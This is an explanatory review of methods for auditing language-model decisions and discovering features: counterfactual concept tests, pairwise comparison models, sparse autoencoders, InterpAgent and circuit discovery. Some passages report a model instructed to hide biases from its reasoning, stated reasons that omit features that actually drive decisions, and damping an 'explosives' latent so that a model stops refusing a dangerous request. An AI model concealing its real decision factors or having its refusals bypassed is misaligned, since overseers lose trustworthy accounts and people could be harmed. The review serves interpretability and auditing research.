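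They also repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. All five runs found an effect for gender, four for English proficiency, four for formal tone, and two for minority ethnicity. No two runs found opposite effects. A single run can therefore miss a real feature, but the effects it finds are unlikely to reverse in another run.

In another check, they rewrote the edits for nine hiring concepts three times and tested them all on the same model without early stopping. The direction of each effect stayed the same, and its size typically varied by less than one point. However, effects ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points for the four concepts the pipeline had previously flagged, and from 0.9 to 3.1 for the five it had not. So a concept the pipeline fails to flag may matter as much as one it flags.

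To test the pipeline on known biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise applicants according to one of 20 concepts. In half the cases, they also told it to hide this from its reasoning. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always with the right direction, and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5 mini misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a citation of the concept. This is good evidence for the testing stage, but it doesn't show how well the pipeline finds unexpected features, because the researchers chose all 20 concepts from those it had already proposed.

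### What the pipeline can miss

The proposing model sees the applications but not the decisions, so it can only suggest concepts that seem plausible in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline will not test a concept that the model does not propose. Their instructions to the model narrow the search further by asking for broad categories and for factors that a biased person would use. A model given these instructions and the Mary and John sentences would probably not suggest the word "keys", which no person would expect to matter.

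An auditor could show the proposing model some of the decisions, as Zhong and colleagues' method does with its two groups of texts. A pattern would then have to be visible in a small sample to be proposed, and the auditor would have to test it on other applications. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adding concepts from human experts, or repeatedly refining the list and discarding concepts that fail.

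The screening step also removes some plausible features. In the hiring task, it rejected 167 of 257 concepts, including all three about the length or wordiness of a résumé. GPT-4.1 mini could not shorten a résumé without deleting accomplishments, so a preference for the longer version might have been reasonable. The step also rejected one version of the age concept because making the applicant older added work experience. Rejecting these edits was sensible, but it left open whether résumé length affects the models.

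Dropping concepts that the reasoning cites also removes some of the largest effects. In the hiring task, English proficiency changed the interview rate by 21.5 points but was dropped because the reasoning cited it in 79% of responses. Living near the workplace had an effect of 20 points and was dropped for the same reason. An auditor who wants to know everything that affects a decision should keep these results. The filter also makes models hard to compare. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported effects in university admissions, but its reasoning mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often that the first check removed 87% of the concepts.

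Finally, the test misses opposite effects that cancel out. If adding a sentence about religion turned 224 rejections into approvals and 224 approvals into rejections, $z$ would be zero, although the sentence might have changed hundreds of decisions. The auditor could detect this by running the same version of each application twice. If two runs of identical text differed in only 125 cases, 448 flips between the two versions would be far too many to attribute to sampling. Arcuschin and colleagues' design runs each version only once, so it doesn't allow this comparison. It also tests concepts one at a time, so it would miss the balanced exclusive-or of tone and length.

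### Pooling the reasons from many comparisons

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, try to rely less on a proposer's initial suggestions. They ask a language model, the judge, to compare two texts at a time. Given two cover letters, for example, the judge describes how they differ and which is stronger on each point. After many comparisons, a second model groups the descriptions into a common list of features.

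A statistical model then estimates a score for every letter on every feature. Let $\Delta$ be the first letter's score on feature $k$ minus the second letter's. The model assumes that

$$P(\text{judge cites } k) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh \Delta) + \gamma_k\big),$$

$$P(\text{first letter is stronger} \mid k \text{ cited}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The term $\log(2\cosh\Delta)$ grows with the size of the difference, whichever letter is ahead. The number $\gamma_k$ measures how readily the judge mentions the feature, and $\beta$ measures its preference for the letter shown first.

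Suppose $\gamma_k = -2$ and $\beta = 0$. If two letters score equally on the feature, the judge cites it 21% of the time. If their scores differ by 2, the judge cites it 50% of the time and, when it does, picks the stronger letter 88% of the time. The method can therefore learn from the features the judge omits as well as those it mentions. It discards features whose scores cannot be determined reliably from the comparisons.

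Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted features, such as years of experience and involvement in open-source software. They counted a planted feature as found if a discovered feature's scores correlated strongly enough with it.

| Method | Planted features found | Discovered features that match exactly one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons with the statistical model | 16 of 16 | 16 of 21 | $3.45 |
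| GPT-5.4 reads all the letters at once | 13 of 16 | 13 of 21 | $0.26 |
| Several models each read a random sample | 12 of 16 | 11 of 23 | $2.35 |
| Pairwise comparisons, with a language model scoring each letter several times | 16 of 16 | 14 of 32 | $6.55 |

The method in the last row makes the same comparisons without the statistical model and also finds all 16 features, so the better coverage seems to come mainly from comparing letters in pairs. The statistical model mostly helps remove unreliable features and separate the others.

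On real data, features discovered from the data predicted only slightly better than guessed ones. In the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Arnaudo and colleagues compared pairs of posts with their replies and discovered 29 features, such as the use of concrete illustrations. Scores on these features predicted which of two replies had been persuasive 62.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. A language model that saw only a description of the task proposed 16 features, which overlapped more with one another but were right 61.3% of the time. Word count alone was right 59.3% of the time. Each figure is uncertain by about three points either way. For a familiar subject such as persuasion, plausible guesses may capture most of the signal that this kind of method can find.

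### Auditing a model from its stated reasons

These experiments find features that distinguish texts or predict an outcome. In an appendix, Arnaudo and colleagues adapt the method to a model's own decisions. The judge first says which of two essays is better overall, then lists the qualities on which the winner is ahead. The statistical model now makes the verdict depend on the sum of the differences over all features:

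$$P(\text{first essay wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k + \beta\Big).$$

In this model, a feature influences the verdicts more when the essays' scores on it vary widely, so the spread of those scores measures the feature's importance.

They applied this to four models from different companies, using 100 essays from each of two collections and 2,000 comparisons per collection. Largely the same features mattered across the models, but their weights differed. For persuasive essays, control of the thesis had nearly the same importance for all four models, while the importance of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. The essays' total scores also correlated well with human grades, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.92.

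The audit depends on the judge's stated reasons, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that these reasons often leave out features that change decisions. A factor like religion in the loan task would therefore seldom appear in the audit's data. Arnaudo and colleagues also told the judges not to count length, topic or the opinion expressed as differences in quality. A judge may still favour longer essays, but it is unlikely to list length as a reason.

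Accurate predictions of the verdicts don't solve this problem. On held-out pairs of essays, the model's squared error in predicting verdicts was 72–85% lower than that of a constant guess. Its squared error in predicting citations was only 3–23% lower than that of assuming the judge cites each feature at a fixed rate. Because the essays' scores are fitted to both the verdicts and the citations, an influence that the judge never mentions can raise an essay's scores on qualities that the judge does mention.

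A list of qualities would not reveal some influences, such as the order of the essays. The preference for one position reached 2.6 on the model's scale, so an essay in the favoured position would beat an equal one 93% of the time. Arnaudo and colleagues could measure this because they already knew about position effects and had included $\beta$ in the model. An auditor could supply the qualities that the judges did list to Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline, which accepts outside concepts, and check whether editing the essays changes the verdicts.

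## Learning features from a model's activations without labels

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text, reflect many properties of that text, including some that nobody has labelled. They can therefore suggest candidate features that a language model would be unlikely to propose, such as "the keys". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations as a long list of separate units, called latents, and an analyst can then check which latents correlate with the model's decisions.

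A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so the model's own neurons make a poor list of features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn a large set of units and describe each text with only a few active ones. Each unit often comes to stand for one concept because, as Peng and colleagues explain, a large collection of texts covers a vast number of concepts but any one sentence contains only a few. Early SAEs, trained on a small language model, had units for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

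### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two parts. The encoder turns a list $x$ of $D$ activations into a list $z$ of $M$ latents, where $M$ can be larger than $D$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the latents. In a common version,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

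The $W$s are tables of learned weights and the $b$s are learned constants. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, which requires no labels.

Suppose there are two activations and three latents. The encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) for the latents, all the constants are zero, and $K = 1$. For the activations (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns the original activations, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For (3, 1), the encoder computes 3, 1 and 2.6. TopK keeps only the 3, so the decoder returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

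Another version drops the TopK rule and adds a penalty on the size of the latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The activations (3, 4) can be described exactly as 3 of the first latent plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours using the third latent alone. The penalty also makes the latents slightly too small. A value of 4.95 gives a lower total loss than 5, although it no longer reconstructs the activations exactly. TopK avoids this shrinkage.

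The analyst chooses $M$ and $K$, which affect how specific the latents are. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) illustrates this with restaurant reviews. With 16 latents, one might be active whenever a review mentions prices, while with 32 there might be separate latents for high and low prices. Larger values can also produce latents that duplicate each other or have no clear meaning.

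Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but neither guarantees that a latent matches a human concept. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different latents.

### Automated labelling

A latent has a value for each text but no name, and there are usually too many latents for people to name by hand. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o to name them, giving it ten texts on which a latent was strongly active and ten on which it was weakly active, and asking for a concept present only in the strong ones. On news headlines, one latent was strongly active on a story about a rescued dog that ended in "a big surprise" and weakly active on a headline about an inspiring bike ride. GPT-4o labelled it "mentions being surprised or shocked".

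To score a label, a second model, GPT-4o mini, reads 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts and marks whether each contains the concept. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If the model marks 80 of the strong texts and 20 of the weak ones, precision, recall and the score are all 0.8. Movva and colleagues generated three labels per latent and kept the one with the highest score.

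Bad labels can hide a useful latent. In a test on restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten labels for each of 20 latents. The median score was 0.79 for the best label of each latent and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the best labels explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, compared with 61% for the worst. One latent was active on disputes about bills and refunds. Its best label alone explained 10% of the variation, but its worst, about managers responding to complaints, had no significant relationship with the ratings.

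The choice of example texts also affects the label. On Wikipedia articles, Movva and colleagues found that using texts from the top 10% of a latent's activations could produce the label "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that responded to European leaders in general. Using the top 20% gave broader labels. Neither setting is always correct, because an analyst may want narrow or broad labels.

### From latents to predictions

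Movva and colleagues combine these steps in a method called HypotheSAEs. It takes texts paired with outcomes, such as loan applications and the decisions on them, and returns concepts that predict the outcomes.

The method first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of the whole text. Movva and colleagues trained the SAE on embeddings from an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. An analyst can therefore audit a commercial model without access to its activations. However, the latents describe the applications as the embedding model represents them, and the audited model may represent them differently.

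The next step selects latents with LASSO, the regression that sets many weights to zero. If $y$ is the list of $N$ outcomes and $Z$ is the table of latent values, LASSO finds the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents with nonzero weights, so the software adjusts $\lambda$ until exactly 20 remain. This step uses every decision in the training data, whereas the proposing model in Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline is never given the decisions.

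GPT-4o then labels the 20 latents, and the final test uses texts that were not used in training. GPT-4o mini marks which of the 20 labelled concepts each text contains, and an ordinary regression predicts the outcome from those marks alone. A concept counts as significant if it still helps predict the outcome when the other 19 are in the regression, at a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This test doesn't use the latents' values, so a misleading label fails even if its latent was a good predictor.

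Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a label can lose. Let $S$ be the absolute difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. If $Z$ means that the latent is active and $\hat{Z}$ means that the text contains the labelled concept, then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}.$$

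Suppose a latent is active in 5% of loan applications, and the approval rate is 30 percentage points higher for these. If the label has a precision and recall of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 11 points, so the labelled concept must still make a difference of at least 19 points. The bound is less useful for small effects. The labels in the main experiments had an average $F_1$ of 0.84, which allows a loss of at least 16 points. Of the 15 significant concepts for headlines, 14 had differences of 16 points or less, so the evidence for these concepts comes from the held-out test.

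### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

The experiments used three real datasets. The first contained about 14,000 pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. The task was to predict which headline got more clicks. The second contained Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third contained speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 with the speaker's party.

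Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics and labels each topic. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples and then revises them. Each method produced 20 concepts per collection. The table shows how many were significant, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome. The second number is the AUC for headlines and speeches (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the share of variation in ratings explained for reviews.

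| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15; 0.69 | 15; 0.76 | 15; 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1; 0.62 | 12; 0.65 | 10; 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5; 0.66 | 11; 0.58 | 8; 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3; 0.65 | 12; 0.78 | 5; 0.68 |

Overall, 45 of the 60 concepts from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 20 to 24 for the other methods. Headlines about surprise or embarrassment got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. Three outside researchers rated the significant concepts for headlines and speeches, and found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and clear. The next best method, BERTopic, had seven such concepts.

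Some of the significant concepts overlap. Six of the 15 for restaurant reviews concern bad service or staff behaviour, including separate entries for "rude or aggressive" and "rude or unprofessional" staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even small differences between such labels can be significant.

The comparison with HypoGeniC is also uneven. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o mini to propose its concepts, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o for labelling. On reviews and speeches, HypoGeniC and NLParam learned from at most 20,000 texts, because they have a language model read every training text for every concept. Movva and colleagues still let both methods cost up to 50 times as much as HypotheSAEs. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.

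The concepts also added to what earlier researchers had found. Five hypotheses from a previous study of the headlines predicted clicks with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. For the speeches, lists of 150 phrases typical of each party gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant concepts from a longer run raised it to 0.74.

In a test with known answers, Movva and colleagues marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics. HypotheSAEs matched two topics exactly, one of them episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its other three labels were related to the true topics but too narrow or too broad, such as New York state routes instead of roads in the north-eastern United States. The average $F_1$ between its labels and the true topics was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two methods.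 With 15 topics, the HypotheSAEs average fell to 0.47. These scores are somewhat favourable, because Movva and colleagues chose the example texts so that the labels would be about as specific as the topics.

### From prediction to relevance

A concept can predict an outcome without causing it. In the congressional speeches, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that the speaker was a Republican, probably because Republicans held the majority and managed the daily schedule. The headline data come closer to an experiment, since Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random. But two headlines for one article usually differ in several ways, so a higher click rate for the surprising one may not be due to surprise.

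An analyst auditing a language model for a bank could use HypotheSAEs to list concepts that predict loan approval, then test each one on edited applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the concepts that o3 proposed. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to look beyond demographic features in hiring decisions.

Without some adjustment, the bank's list might consist mostly of signs of a high income. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for other variables that the researcher names. If the bank names income and debt, the method looks for latents that help to predict approval beyond what income and debt already predict. The method can adjust only for confounders that the bank has thought of and recorded.

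LASSO can also miss interactions. In the balanced exclusive-or of tone and length, neither feature alone is associated with approval, so the selection step would drop the latents for both. It could detect the pattern only if the SAE had learned a latent for a combination of the two, such as long formal letters.

The method loses other features before selection. Movva and colleagues measured how much each step reduced predictive accuracy. On the headlines, replacing the embeddings with latents caused the largest loss, lowering the AUC by 0.08, and a larger SAE did not help. On the reviews, accuracy fell mainly when labels replaced the latents. On the speeches, it fell only when the method kept 20 of the 4,096 latents, which suggests that the discarded latents included other predictive features.

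### Poor results on known concepts

Two large evaluations from 2025 raised doubts about whether SAEs are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B and compared them with probes trained on SAE latents. They repeated the main tests on a Llama model.

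Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE latents to help when an ordinary probe is hard to train, as they explain in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*. If one latent already represents the concept, a probe should need fewer examples to find it. They tested tasks with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on some tasks, but the researchers could not find a way of combining the two that consistently did better than combining ordinary probes alone.

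In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts, using synthetic texts that either contained a concept or did not. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAEs, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model directly. Subtracting the average activation of one group of texts from that of the other, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender, was among the best methods.

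Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing a model's output so that it includes a given concept, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about where to travel. To steer with an SAE, they found the latent that best predicted the concept and increased its value while the model wrote. They found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training, and that SAEs were not competitive.

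Part of the gap in steering may have come from using the wrong latents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can perform about as well as LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, when researchers select and label the latents properly. By then, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

### Are sparse autoencoders better at discovery?

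Peng and colleagues reply that detection and steering both start from a concept already named, whereas discovery has to produce one. They argue that poor results on detection are unsurprising, because a probe trained directly on the activations can use information that an SAE's reconstruction loses. They say this loss matters less in discovery, because an analyst can test each candidate concept without using the latent again.

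That argument covers false candidates but not missed ones. If an SAE has no latent for the feature that drives the behaviour, no later test will reveal it. The drop in accuracy on the headlines suggests that this happens in practice.

The two evaluations also covered more than known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to look for spurious correlations and dataset faults, which can both involve finding a pattern that nobody has named. The latents initially looked promising, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results. This is direct evidence against SAEs having a general advantage in discovery, although these tasks were a small part of the study.

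The best evidence for the reply comes from an experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, whose first two authors, Movva and Peng, also lead the reply. They ran HypotheSAEs on the three real collections but replaced the latents with something else:

| What the method selects and labels | Significant concepts, out of 60 | Average predictive score | Average $F_1$ of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
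| SAE latents | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Single numbers from the embedding | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Principal components of the embedding | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| Neurons of a small network trained to predict the outcome | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |

The SAE produced 50% more significant concepts than the best alternative, but its predictions were only slightly better. Its benefit therefore seems to be that its units are easier to describe and overlap less, which matters to an auditor who needs concepts to test. However, the best alternative still produced two-thirds as many concepts, which is a lot for a method without an SAE. Individual embedding dimensions are also a weak alternative, because their training does not push them to match concepts.

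Other methods can also do well without SAEs. Arnaudo and colleagues found all 16 features planted in cover letters by having a language model compare the letters in pairs. They did not test an SAE, and Movva and colleagues' test used language models from 2024, so neither study shows how SAEs compare with the best current alternatives.

Other useful results involve no competition between methods. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares the latents active on different models' answers and reports that xAI's Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions. Peng and colleagues cite a study that used latents to find that people rating chatbot answers often preferred toxic responses. They also cite work that uses circuits built from latents to trace how a model plans a rhyme.

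Peng and colleagues are right that a method can fail at detecting named concepts and still be good at suggesting new ones. The results with HypotheSAEs support using SAEs as one source of candidates, but they don't show that discovery requires an SAE or that an SAE will find features that a strong language model would miss.

### Finding latents by comparing groups of prompts

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome to predict. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which looks for latents that separate groups of prompts. A language model runs the search and then revises the labels through repeated experiments.

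A user might ask for latents related to Spanish. The software runs prompts in Spanish and other languages through the model and records how active each latent is on each prompt. For each latent, it then uses a rank-sum test, which orders all the prompts by activation and checks whether the Spanish ones tend to rank higher. The software corrects for the number of latents tested and drops those with small differences, even if the differences are statistically significant. A language model then screens the remaining candidates.

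Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on Gemma-2 models with five families of languages. The statistical tests returned 571 to 3,394 latents per family, and the screening kept 6 to 30 of these. They also found latents for Python code, mathematical notation and harmful requests. The chosen latents were significantly more active on prompts from their category than on random prompts. This is expected, because the system selects latents for almost the same property.

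In one case, they asked for a latent related to explosives and then reduced its activity while the model answered. The model stopped refusing a dangerous request but still refused an unrelated illegal one. This is evidence that the latent contributes to some refusals, which comparing groups of prompts cannot show. However, the evidence comes from very few prompts and concerns a unit inside the model, so an analyst would still have to edit the request to find out which words led to the refusal.

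The system also groups prompts by their activations without using the labels. With 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, the groups had an agreement score of 0.315 with the true languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. K-means, a standard method, scored 0.118. But with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages and the same default settings, the system scored only 0.024 and produced 271 groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. They acknowledge that the search for latents needs prompts with group labels, and they leave discovery without labels to future work.

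By Peng and colleagues' standard, a request for Spanish latents starts from a known concept, and the system discovers where the model represents it. An auditor could search for unknown features by grouping loan applications by decision instead of by topic. The system would then return latents that are more active on approved or rejected applications, whose labels would suggest features to test.

### Do the revised labels improve?

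InterpAgent treats a latent's first label as a hypothesis. A language model writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent if the label is right and 12 similar prompts that should not. The software measures the latent's activations on these prompts and scores the label on seven measures, including how well another model can use the label to predict which texts activate the latent. The language model then examines the weakest scores and writes a new label. After up to four revisions, the software ranks all the labels on each measure and averages the ranks.

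One latent's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the text was in informal French. For another latent, labels about computer code and medical research did similarly well, so the system reported that the latent had no single meaning.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often the original label or one of its revisions came first:

| Model writing the labels | Latents | Original label first | A revised label first |
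|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently improves the labels, but their appendix shows that one original label competes against four revisions. If all five were equally good, each would come first 20% of the time by chance, so a revision would win 80% of the time. With Gemini, revisions won almost exactly that often. With Claude, the original label won for 10 of 60 latents, which is not meaningfully different from the 12 or so expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original won nearly twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that its typical revision made the label worse.

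This calculation assumes that the five labels are interchangeable. If the four revisions were near copies that always scored similarly, they would act almost like a single competitor. A revised label would then win by luck closer to 50% of the time, and all three results would look better. However, similar labels can score very differently. Two revisions for the French latent described informal French in discussions of technology in almost the same words. For one, the prompts that should have activated the latent did so much more strongly than the others (a difference of 1.39 standard deviations). For the other, they activated it less (−0.72). With so much noise, a revised label would probably win by luck nearer to 80% of the time.

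Revision may still help with particular latents. For the French one, prompts based on the original label did not change its activity, but prompts based on three of the four revisions did. A fairer overall test would compare the original label with only the final revision, using the same new prompts for both. Revision costs about 0.6 cents per latent with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.02 cents for a single label.

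### What the groups leave out

InterpAgent can search a model's neurons directly, without an SAE, if they are easy enough to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied it to a model whose training had forced most of its weights to zero, which tends to give each neuron a clearer role. They used 16 groups of Python prompts, such as import statements and strings in single or double quotation marks, and the search found distinctive neurons for every group. Other researchers had already identified by hand four neurons that are important when this model closes a string with the matching quotation mark. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes, whereas the manual work had taken about a day.

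One of the neurons the comparison missed helps the model recognise that a string has begun. It is active on both kinds of quotation mark, so it doesn't distinguish the two groups. An auditor who compares approved and rejected applications would likewise miss a feature that appears in all of them. If every applicant writes in formal English, no latent for formality will separate the two groups, even if the model would reject the same applications in casual language.

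## Finding circuits when the task has several unknown mechanisms

A language model may process some texts differently from others, even when it gives the same answer to all of them. Suppose the bank's model assesses short applications with one set of components and long applications with another. If an analyst could sort the applications by the components involved, the two groups would differ in length, and the analyst would discover a feature that nobody had suggested. Standard methods for finding circuits don't do this sorting. They return one circuit for all the prompts that the analyst has defined as one task.

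### How standard circuit discovery works

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes three steps for finding a circuit. The analyst chooses a behaviour, with prompts that elicit it and a measure of success, then divides the model into components, and finally removes the connections that the behaviour does not need. In GPT-2 small, the components are 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. The MLP layers process each word position separately. Each component's output feeds every later component, so there are roughly 32,000 connections.

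To score a connection on one prompt, the analyst can use activation patching, replacing the value the connection carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. This takes a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores from a few runs. If a connection $e$ carries the value $z$ on the clean prompt $x$ and $z'$ on the corrupted one, its score is approximately

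$$s(e; x) \approx (z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z},$$

where $m$ is the measure of success, usually the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. A more reliable variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The software then averages each connection's scores over all the prompts and ranks the connections. It keeps the smallest number of top-ranked connections that reaches a target level of faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $G$ as

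$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$m(G)$ is the full model's result. $m(C)$ is the result when the circuit's connections keep their clean values and all the others carry values from the corrupted prompt. $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every connection carries corrupted values. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −1 with no circuit and 3 with the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than no circuit.

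Averaging each connection's scores across prompts assumes that the model processes every prompt the same way. Suppose one connection scores 1 on 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.1 on all of them. The averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so the first connection ranks lower, although it may be essential for those prompts. Faithfulness is also an average, so a circuit that fails completely on that 5% could still score about 0.95.

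Automating the search further does not remove this assumption. Khadka trained a single program to prune circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven new ones. On a simple logic puzzle, the program's first circuit had 1,175 connections and a faithfulness of 0.83, by a related measure. After brief further training, it produced a better circuit with 290 connections. But a person still chose each behaviour and supplied the clean and corrupted prompts.

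### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset deliberately mixes two tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. For example, a prompt might put a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then break off after "Box D contains the". They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 600 prompts from either task or 300 from each, and kept 5% of the model's connections every time. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts:

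| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits fail on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for addition and entity binding. But the mixed circuit does at least as well as both, so we can't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. It outperforms the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, so ranking connections by their average score evidently doesn't always select the best 5%.

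Nobody would mix these two tasks by accident, but a single task can also hide several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, they added a third person to the Mary and John sentences, replaced the names with letters, or changed which of eight boxes a prompt asked about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. A transfer failed if the circuit's faithfulness fell short of that of the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. The table counts the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models:

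| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated list | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. An analyst who pooled the questions about all eight boxes would have obtained one circuit, with no indication that the box's position mattered.

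### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups, then running an ordinary circuit search on each group. Their method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, doesn't prescribe how to sort them. In their experiments, the software scored every connection on every prompt without averaging the scores. For each prompt, it marked the smallest set of connections that made up 99% of the total score. It then compressed these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and used k-means to group prompts with similar numbers.

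In one test, the software received an unlabelled mixture of Mary and John sentences and repeated lists. For GPT-2 small, it divided them into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits for the list groups had high faithfulness on lists and close to zero on almost all the Mary and John sentences, and the other circuits showed the reverse. When the researchers assigned prompts to groups at random, every circuit worked on both tasks.

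The results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, 87–100% of the prompts fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, but random groups also showed some division in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The method therefore seems to detect large differences in mechanism but miss subtle ones.

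The within-task tests also gave the software the number of variants, because its automatic rule for choosing the number of groups split these datasets too finely. An analyst looking for unknown features would not have that number. The analyst would also have to read the prompts in each group to work out what they have in common.

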